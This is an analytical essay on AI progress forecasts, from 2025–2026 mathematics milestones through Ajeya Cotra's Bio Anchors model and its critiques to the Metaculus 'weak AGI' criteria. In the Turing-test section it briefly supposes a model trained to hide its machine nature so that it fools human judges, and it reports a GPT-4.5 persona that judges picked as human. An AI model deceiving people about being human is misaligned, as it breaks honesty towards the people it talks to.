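### From the olympiad to open problems

Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's gold-medal systems of July 2025 each solved five of the six IMO problems, for 35 points out of 42. Both failed on problem 6, usually the hardest. IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and a panel of former medallists graded OpenAI's. A year later, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems got a perfect 42.

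Epoch AI's FrontierMath is meant to be harder, with problems written by professional mathematicians and a top level, Tier 4, of research difficulty. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of the problems by September 2026. Soon afterwards, it solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The two scores come from slightly different tests, since Epoch had corrected many faulty problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but these changes can't account for most of the rise.

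Comparisons with people are less reliable. Epoch recruited eight teams of four or five strong mathematicians for FrontierMath's human baseline and tried to give each team a specialist in every subject. A doctoral student who listed a field as a favourite could count as a specialist, and Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* acknowledges that expertise was underrepresented. A model that beats such a team may still do worse than the few people who work on a problem's exact topic.

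All these problems had known answers. It was much less clear whether AI could solve open ones, and in October 2025 OpenAI gave people good reason to doubt its claims. One of its managers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found already published solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution.

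The claims of 2026 are much better documented. On 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The paper presents a proof that it can, in a vortex that tightens as it spirals inward.

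The Clay Institute would accept a proof of any one of four statements as a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. Statements A and B say that flows always stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid, and C and D say that some flow breaks down, with a smooth outside force allowed. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D using such a force. If the proof is correct, it solves the official problem but doesn't show that a flow can break down without an outside force.

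Roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* adds that OpenAI began after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. The two had worked on a different set of fluid equations, and a dispute over credit followed.

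Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the Navier–Stokes problem as settled on the day of the announcement. But on 20 November, Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* still reported that the Navier–Stokes proof appeared correct to mathematicians, who had not fully vetted it. OpenAI's own Lean check makes a simple slip in the argument unlikely, but it doesn't replace a check by outsiders that the code states the right problem.

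Outsiders have made that check for the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems. It concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and it had been open since 1859. On 20 November, Alpöge released a Lean proof of about 17 million lines, which he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the last, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the code must also state the hypothesis correctly and the proof must not depend on hidden assumptions.

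A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the Lean language and its main mathematics library, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they exported the proof to an inert file, so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere, and ran it through several independent checkers. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

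The two organisations certified only the proof of the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a broader version, the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to the newsletter thezvi, which should make it easier to understand.

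The Riemann hypothesis is proved, as securely as software can establish it, and the Navier–Stokes problem is very probably solved too. How much of the work the AI did also matters for timelines. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. At OpenAI, people chose the problem and decided how many agents would work on it. Both cases go well beyond what most forecasters thought possible by 2026, though neither shows an AI running a research programme alone.

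### What AI researchers expected

The tournament's AI experts were few and partly self-selected. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed a much larger population, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is stricter than most definitions of AGI because "every task" includes physical work.

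| Survey | Respondents | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | About 740 | About 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 (published September 2026) | More than 1,000 | 2042 |

The median forecast barely moved between 2016 and 2022, although the 2022 survey took place in the summer, after Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato. Some forecasters were cutting ten years from their timelines, while the typical researcher cut about one. The large change came in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecasters who updated in early 2022 therefore moved in the same direction as the field, more than a year earlier. This supports the direction of their update, though researchers may have been following public opinion rather than reassessing the evidence.

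The surveys also asked about 32 specific milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 group did very well. Of the twelve milestones whose timing he could judge, six came earlier than expected and six later. The 2022 group did badly. All nine milestones that had been met came earlier than the researchers predicted, and they had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

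Several of the nine milestones had already been met before the survey. The researchers expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten a champion in 2019. Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

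Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of a date. If a task seems hard but not hopeless, "about six years" sounds as right in 2022 as it did in 2016. People who always gave the same number of years would have moved their dates six years later over that period, while people who had learned nothing new should have kept their dates fixed. The median milestone moved three years later. The major exception was mathematics, where the date for proving theorems fit for a top journal moved from 2066 to 2037. Researchers did update heavily on this in 2022, but their new date still appears to have been about eleven years too late.

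The headline dates are also fragile because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 2016 survey included a second version of the same basic question. This version, which followed questions about particular occupations, was about when machines would be able to do all occupations better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should nearly agree, but the median was 2061 for "every task" and 2138 for all occupations. In 2023 the medians were still 69 years apart, at 2047 and 2116. That gap is about five times as large as the whole shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

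A similar effect appeared in the tournament's survey of the public. People who expressed the risk of human extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. Experts may be less affected by the format, though the Forecasting Research Institute tested this only on the public.

These effects make any single survey's estimate nearly useless as a prediction. Changes between surveys are more informative because AI Impacts kept the wording the same each time. But only 17% of the researchers contacted in 2022 responded, and only about 6% of the respondents had answered in 2016, so part of any change could come from who chose to reply.

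The 2024 survey still badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the survey's median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's, was about 2054. The Riemann proof came about 28 years earlier than that. o1 was already public when the researchers answered, less than two years before the proof.

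### The same mistake in 2025

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, published his review in October 2026 and assessed his own predictions along with other people's. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That August he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects forecasts from experts and superforecasters.

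In 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than those of most people on the panel. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off".

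Todd offers two explanations. First, in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable hedge against a slowdown. Second, he made an arithmetic error. If a benchmark score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress would take a score of 10% to 20%, but he tended to expect something closer to 12%. (Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so this extrapolation only works early on.) He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both habits at the end of 2025.

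The review is slanted towards its conclusion in places. Todd says that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, but the article he links to attributes that claim to OpenAI. He also gives a lot of space to benchmarks and mathematics, where forecasters did worst. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the mathematical results, which may reflect insight or just unusual optimism.

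Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. According to Todd, AI company leaders were mostly a little early, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, described very rapid progress, and events moved about 70–90% as quickly. That was still closer than most of the cautious forecasts. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but the superforecasters' forecast was already too low by July.

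Forecasts about ordinary work were more accurate. Most of the panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, within Todd's stated range. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. That result supports people who expected slow progress in 2022, although many who expected fast progress on benchmarks had predicted it too.

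## Ajeya Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

The tournament's forecasters and the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys mostly gave numbers without showing how they reached them. Ajeya Cotra published a complete model, so readers can check which of her assumptions held up. She released it in draft in September 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. The model, known as Bio Anchors (short for biological anchors), uses estimates from biology to guess how much computation TAI would need. Its median date for TAI was about 2050.

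### How the 2020 model worked

Cotra estimated how much computation a developer would need to train transformative AI (TAI), and how much a developer could afford in each future year. TAI becomes affordable when the second amount reaches the first, though building it might take a little longer.

Nobody had trained such a system, so she had no direct measurement of the requirement. Her main approach was to assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a human brain, and then to estimate how much training it would need with the methods of 2020:

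training computation = operations per second × seconds per training example × number of examples

Cotra called the middle quantity the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. It is about one second for GPT-3, which predicts the next word, but might be hours or longer for a system that learns to plan experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that a brain-sized network performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and needs 2 × 10¹³ examples. Training would take 2 × 10²⁸ operations with one-second examples, tens of thousands of times more than GPT-3 used, and 7 × 10³¹ with one-hour examples.

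Cotra averaged several anchors instead of committing to one horizon, and gave the more plausible ones more weight. The strangest anchor was all the computation performed by animal nervous systems over evolutionary history, included because evolution eventually produced human intelligence. Alexander confirms in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his 2026 post-mortem on the model, that nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for nearly all of that computation. Cotra also left a 20% chance that scaling up 2020 methods wouldn't produce TAI with any realistic amount of computation.

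The amount of computation developers could afford depended on three trends. Cotra assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, that developers would spend more on their largest training runs, and that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Researchers combine these trends into effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, each operation counts as two.

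If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the time to AGI is the increase needed, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), divided by the orders of magnitude gained each year. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in the model at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year covers 0.56 of them annually, so the whole distance would take about 22 years. Lengthening the training examples from one second to one hour multiplies the compute requirement by 3,600 but adds only about six years. A modest error in the growth rate can matter more, because it compounds every year.

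### The August 2022 update

In 2020, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and 50% by 2050. In 2022, she gave it about a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her probability for 2036 more than doubled, while her probability for 2050 rose by only ten percentage points.

Readers noticed that this forecast gives TAI an almost 4% chance of arriving in each year of the late 2030s, but only a 1% chance in each year of the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on training was growing quickly because it had started from a low base, and that developers would find it hard to keep multiplying their budgets once they were spending tens of billions of dollars. If the boom ended without TAI, progress would slow and the yearly chance of TAI would fall.

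A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, quotes Cotra as saying that the changes came largely from "thinking about things more and talking about them with people". This suggests that Chinchilla, PaLM and the other results of that spring were not the main cause. Her most important reason was an argument about what a transformative system would need to do. She had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research, but now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. Suppose human developers needed another ten years to build an AI scientist. With AI assistants that made them ten times faster, they would need only one year, and the AI scientist would then transform everything else.

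This lower bar also weakened her case for long horizons. She had expected that a transformative system would need to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability might require examples lasting hours. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that developers could train it with less compute. But a system that only had to speed up AI research might not need this ability. It could learn programming inefficiently from the huge amount of existing code, which shows much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and experimenting behind its result.

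She therefore gave substantial weight to the possibility that a language model scaled to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. Her old short-horizon anchor had assumed an average of about 32 seconds per example, while a language model needs about one second. Using the lower figure reduces the requirement by a factor of about 30, which shortens the timeline by two to three years at the growth rate above.

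Several smaller changes also moved Cotra's estimate earlier. The 2020 model had extended past trends in hardware and algorithms. She now expected profitable early systems to attract more investment and automate parts of research, speeding up progress before TAI arrived. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated, though correcting this shortened her timeline by less than two years. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, which she had mostly expected. Surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks like MATH and MMLU also changed her estimate a little, and she thought perhaps it should have changed it more.

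She also had reasons for caution, although she considered them much weaker. One was Chinchilla, which implied that a network with 1,000 times as many parameters needs about 1,000 times as much data. Her model, which assumed a brain-sized network, had allowed for only about 250 times as much, and the difference would delay TAI by about a year.

She was also surprised that companies hadn't done more with language models commercially. She had expected assistants that wrote emails or did simple shopping, and coding tools that people were more excited about. She thought the models might be less impressive than they looked, or harder to make useful than she had assumed. This reason for longer timelines didn't hold up well. ChatGPT came out three months later, and in December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.5 billion. A year earlier, Cotra had predicted about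 $17 billion, as she wrote in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

Cotra still rejected some common arguments for very short timelines. She didn't expect researchers to stumble on a single core of intelligence that would suddenly make AI general, and she gave only about a 15% chance that training TAI would cost less than $10 billion. She also disagreed with people who cited EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, as evidence that AI could already learn as efficiently as people. She argued that it needed those hours to learn facts, such as which way the paddle moves, that a person picks up in under a minute.

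Cotra also disclosed possible biases in both directions. A big change would make her earlier work look bad, which gave her an incentive to update too slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she had heard constant criticism that her timelines were too long and very little that they were too short.

The weakest part of the update is its assumption that human labour limits AI research. One reader objected that computing power is often the real limit. The record MATH and MMLU scores had come from fairly simple techniques and massive amounts of computation, and replacing the people wouldn't have made the computers any faster. If that is right, automating the researchers would speed up progress much less than tenfold.

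### The error in algorithmic progress

Alexander's post-mortem relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who replaced the assumptions behind this kind of model with Epoch AI's measurements. According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute to grow by about 3.6 times a year, but it grew by about 10.7 times a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the second by about 140,000.

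Actual growth was 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, about 1.85 times the model's 0.56. If growth is constant, a gap that would take 30 years to close at the model's rate takes about 16 at the actual rate, which moves a forecast of 2050 to 2036.

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error in Cotra's forecast. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, but the factor in Epoch AI's data was about 3.0. Correcting that number alone would have brought her date forward to about 2038. Her estimates of computing prices and spending were fairly close. She left out the trend towards longer training runs.

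Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that the computation needed to match an early network called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. It halved about every 16 months, which is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra used a lower rate because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for transformative AI.

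Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment went the wrong way. Alexander explains that later research found very different rates of progress on different tasks. By 2019, researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on a task like AlexNet's, but the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve. But the adjustment accounts for only part of the error. If she had used 1.7 unchanged, effective compute would have grown by about 4.6 times a year, and the constant-growth rule would have given about 2045.

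Critics questioned the model's growth assumptions before the post-mortem. One reader of the 2022 update asked whether Cotra still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested that it doubled every year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also argued that progress would be faster than the model assumed. He added that the model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers instead of ranges for important growth rates. This criticism seems fair, because the 2020 model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as Alexander's median in 2026.

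The corrected figure is uncertain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three estimates of the yearly improvement. Epoch AI's work implies about 2.8 times, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues gives about 3, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4. These are close, but some improvements help large models much more than small ones, so no single multiplier is correct at every scale. Anyone who projects a threefold yearly gain forward assumes it will hold for training runs far larger than any so far.

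### Why Crox got 2030

The constant-growth rule gives 2036, but Alexander reports that Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into a newer model. Tom Davidson, a researcher now at Forethought, published that model in 2023 as an extension of Cotra's. He added a feedback loop in which, as AI takes over more tasks, investors put more money into it and AI does more of the research, so the next systems arrive sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them.

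Feedback explains only part of the difference, because Davidson's model started from an earlier date. It originally forecast full automation of the economy around 2040 according to Crox, or 2043 according to Alexander. Crox's review shows that faster growth explains only some of the rest.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
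| Lower requirement for full automation | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Both changes, in three scenarios (growth slows in all but the most aggressive) | From 2026 to 2035, averaging 2030 |

With only the growth figures corrected, the model gives late 2034, close to the simple rule's 2036. To get to 2030, Crox also had to cut the model's estimate of how much computation full automation requires by a factor of 5,000, from 10³⁶ effective operations to 2 × 10³². Alexander's summary leaves out this change, which makes the correction sound simpler than it was.

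Crox derived the lower requirement from what AI could already do. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective operations and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude. Together, these estimates leave about 5.3 orders of magnitude to go, which would take about five years at the recent rate of growth. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. He also tried values from 1% to 10%, and distances from 4.5 to 8 orders of magnitude. In his most aggressive scenario, AI could perform every task by the end of 2026, which clearly isn't going to happen.

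Crox's review also uses different growth rates from the ones Alexander quotes, comparing actual growth of about 12 times a year with about 2.5 times in Davidson's original model. With these figures, the simple rule shortens 30 years to 11 and gives 2031 instead of 2036. The lower starting figure of 2.5 may suit Cotra's model better, since covering twelve orders of magnitude in 30 years requires average growth of about 2.5 times a year. Correcting for growth alone therefore gives a date between 2031 and 2036, depending on the method.

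Faster growth in computation means developers will reach Cotra's estimated requirement for AGI sooner, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is right. Nobody has reached AGI, so nobody knows how much computation it needs. At first sight this uncertainty hardly matters, because if AGI needs 1,000 times more computation than Cotra assumed, growth of 12 times a year would make up the difference in under three years.

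But growth probably can't continue at that rate for long. Crox thought the recent pace could last only until around 2030, because after that a leading company would have to spend close to $1 trillion on data centres. If growth then fell to a doubling each year, growing by the same factor of 1,000 would take ten years, and AGI would arrive around 2040. Cotra's 2022 median could then be right even though her growth rate was wrong.

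### What became of the critics' objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the method in 2021. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, just as extrapolation would not have helped anyone build an aeroplane before people knew how. Alexander replies that no such change has happened. He considers reasoning models the nearest candidate but too small a departure to count, and says most progress still comes from larger training runs and steadily better algorithms.

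Yudkowsky also argued that if the existing approach wasn't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first, so TAI would come before the 2050s whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly. Alexander thinks this was basically right, although deep learning sped up rather than being replaced. The argument did well as a prediction of which way forecasts would move, but it gives no date, so we can't use it to judge whether 2040 was early enough.

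The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing, would continue. Alexander thinks this turned out not to matter, because AGI seems likely to arrive before the trend breaks down. Nostalgebraist also argued more broadly that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two casual guesses, and gave algorithmic progress as a minor example. Alexander concedes that the guess about algorithmic progress turned out to be the model's most important error.

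A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have largely determined Cotra's answer, and that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. The commenter found it suspicious that her 2022 update moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander replied that she'd had little room to choose, because almost nobody else had tried to measure algorithmic progress. The commenter answered that her update made about five changes that shortened her timelines, none of which simply raised the figure for algorithmic progress.

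The commenter is right that the model was flexible. Another forecaster reported putting different values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. The 2050 median therefore depended heavily on judgement, though this doesn't show that she worked backwards from a comfortable answer. The later models that give 2030 also depend heavily on judgement, and the forecasters who built them also work among people who expect AGI soon.

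### Was the move to 2040 too small?

TAI's failure to arrive so far would, by itself, have moved Cotra's forecast later. In 2022 she gave TAI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, though readers pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with only 15% by 2030. Taking her figures at face value, someone who had since learned only that TAI hadn't arrived would now have a median of about 2045. Any argument for an earlier date has to rest on the evidence about growth and capabilities.

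That evidence is fairly strong. Her 2022 median was 18 years away. If she was still assuming growth of 3.6 times a year, correcting it to 10.7 shortens the wait to about ten years, which gives 2032. This somewhat overstates the change, because she had already allowed for some acceleration. She was right to move earlier, but given what we know about growth, she probably should have moved four to eight years further, to the early or middle 2030s. This assumes her estimate of the requirement is roughly right, which remains untested.

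Her own recent statements suggest a larger change. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. That level of automation is close to the lower bar for TAI she adopted in 2022, when she gave only a 5% chance that TAI would arrive in the four years from 2027 to 2030. In January she also gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the leading expert in every field by December, but thought the most likely outcome was "nothing too crazy". By March she already considered her January forecasts for software tasks much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

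Cotra now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post, quotes her view that Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". "Naively" is an important qualifier, and she also called for much more and better evidence. These remarks are not a new median, but they would be hard to reconcile with one of 2040.

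Other modellers have changed their forecasts too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that full automation of AI research was closer, and approaching faster, than he had thought. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. METR's estimate is also ahead of Crox's central scenario, in which AI barely speeds up progress in 2026 and 2027. But the METR estimate covers only one company and measures progress by performance on well-specified tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than the boldest forecasts assume.

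METR's report also bears on the objection that computing power, not labour, limits AI research. In Davidson's original model, doubling the research effort produces about 1.25 doublings in software efficiency. If the figure is above one, then once AI does all the research, each improvement leads to a larger one, even without more chips. If experiments need more computing power than companies have, the real figure could be lower and the acceleration could stop. Davidson treats the report as moderate evidence that it won't. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check it.

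## The Metaculus questions that remain unresolved

Cotra's date of 2040 is still too far off to check. Forecasters on Metaculus gave much earlier dates. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* recorded that their median for "weakly general AI" fell from about 2042 to 2033 in the spring of 2022, and soon afterwards to 2029. A year later, after the release of GPT-4, the median was late 2025, which has now passed. That question and Metaculus's harder one, about the "first general AI system", were both still open on 26 October 2026.

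Both questions have written criteria for when and how they resolve, so they should be easier to judge than Cotra's forecast, because nobody has to agree on what AGI means. But the criteria combine tests that no developer has much reason to run together, so a question could remain unresolved either because AI can't pass them or because nobody has tried.

### Four tests for one system

The weaker question opened in January 2020, and its original title had no "weakly" in it. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* admits that AGI is hard to define and proposes a definition tied to existing benchmarks, which it calls "an arguably somewhat lower bar". A single software system has to do four things, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

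- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande, or on a comparable test where people score 90% or more;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students (600 points in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
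- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe what is on the screen while it plays. This rule is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs sold as one product.

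A public demonstration would settle the question, and so would a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. A company's announcement that AGI has arrived doesn't count unless it covers these four tests. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

### Conversation and exams

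The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest that ended around 2019. Its silver prize was for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a text conversation, and nobody ever won it.

The best-known recent substitute is a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Each judge messaged a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young character who used internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation would get about 50%, so the judges found the machine more convincing than the real people. Without those instructions, judges picked it 36% of the time.

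Whether this satisfies the first criterion depends on what "of the type" means. In its later years the Loebner contest gave judges about 25 minutes per round, and five minutes leaves much less time to identify a machine. A forum commenter also pointed out that judges could simply ask how to make a chemical weapon. A mainstream chatbot replies with a stiff lecture, while most people would also refuse but probably in fewer words. A developer could train a model to refuse more naturally, but the only reason to do so would be to win an imitation game. The criterion is arguably met, though someone applying it strictly could reasonably say no.

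The Winograd test requires working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 on WinoGrande in March 2023, just short of the 90% threshold. A year earlier, Google's ST-MoE had reached 96.1% after further training on examples from the test, but it couldn't have held a conversation or played a video game. A general model of 2026 would very probably pass the threshold, given how much such models have improved on much harder language tests.

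GPT-4 also passed the SAT threshold, scoring 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section. The criterion requires the whole exam to be given as images, which OpenAI didn't do, but models can now read a printed page with little difficulty. The remaining obstacle is the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Developers rarely publish what their training data contains, but it includes huge amounts of web text and almost certainly more than ten SAT exams. One commenter on Victor Li's Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, doubted that anyone would leave SAT questions out of a training run just to meet Metaculus's criterion. Leading models have the ability, but none is known to meet the condition as written.

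### Montezuma's Revenge

Forecasters mention the Atari game more often than any other criterion when they explain why the question is still open. The player explores an underground temple full of traps and scores nothing until he has climbed down, dodged a skull and fetched a key. A program that learns by trial and error starts with random moves, which almost never reach the key, so it has almost no rewards to learn from.

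Researchers solved Montezuma's Revenge quite early. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari collection, including this one. But Agent57 needed billions of frames of practice, and the 100-hour limit allows only about 22 million at 60 frames a second.

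Language models have a different advantage, because they already know what a key or a ladder is for. In an early test in 2025, a blogger gave OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, a much simpler platform game with a similar structure. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* reports that Operator worked out how to use a grappling tool that the instructions barely explained. It then got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving up, and it finished only after several hints. The blogger concluded that AI now met the Montezuma criterion "per its original intention". That seems too generous, since finishing a short game with human hints is much easier than getting through 24 rooms without them. The post also treats the other three criteria as met long ago but gives no scores, and it wrongly describes the Turing test as two hours long, which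 is the length in the stronger question.

The closest attempt came in September 2026, when an enthusiast published a video of GPT-6 Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge itself. The enthusiast doubted that the run met the question's detailed criteria.

In a similar run the same month, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had Astra play all of Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, software paused the game while the model thought, then carried out the moves it had chosen. The run took about 24 hours, of which roughly two were play, and either figure is within the question's time limit. But the model received information about the player's position as well as screenshots, and the Metaculus criterion allows only what is on the screen. CozyBlaze warned against treating the run as a benchmark.

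Still, the result was impressive by the standards of a year earlier. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for when an AI agent would win Portal 2, the sequel, on its first run was May 2029, though only a small group of users had made predictions. Astra hasn't done exactly that, but it has come much closer than most of them probably expected.

It's also unclear what "learn" means for a model that has read about Montezuma's Revenge. Walkthroughs of the game have been online for decades, and the criteria limit SAT exams in the training data but not game guides. A judge might accept a model that finished the game from memory of a guide, or might decide that it had learned nothing from play. Whoever wrote the criteria in 2020 presumably had neither case in mind.

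A single model like Astra, which converses, solves mathematics problems and plays games, looks like the kind of system the "unified" rule describes. But no one has demonstrated all four abilities in such a model under the stated conditions.

### The model car

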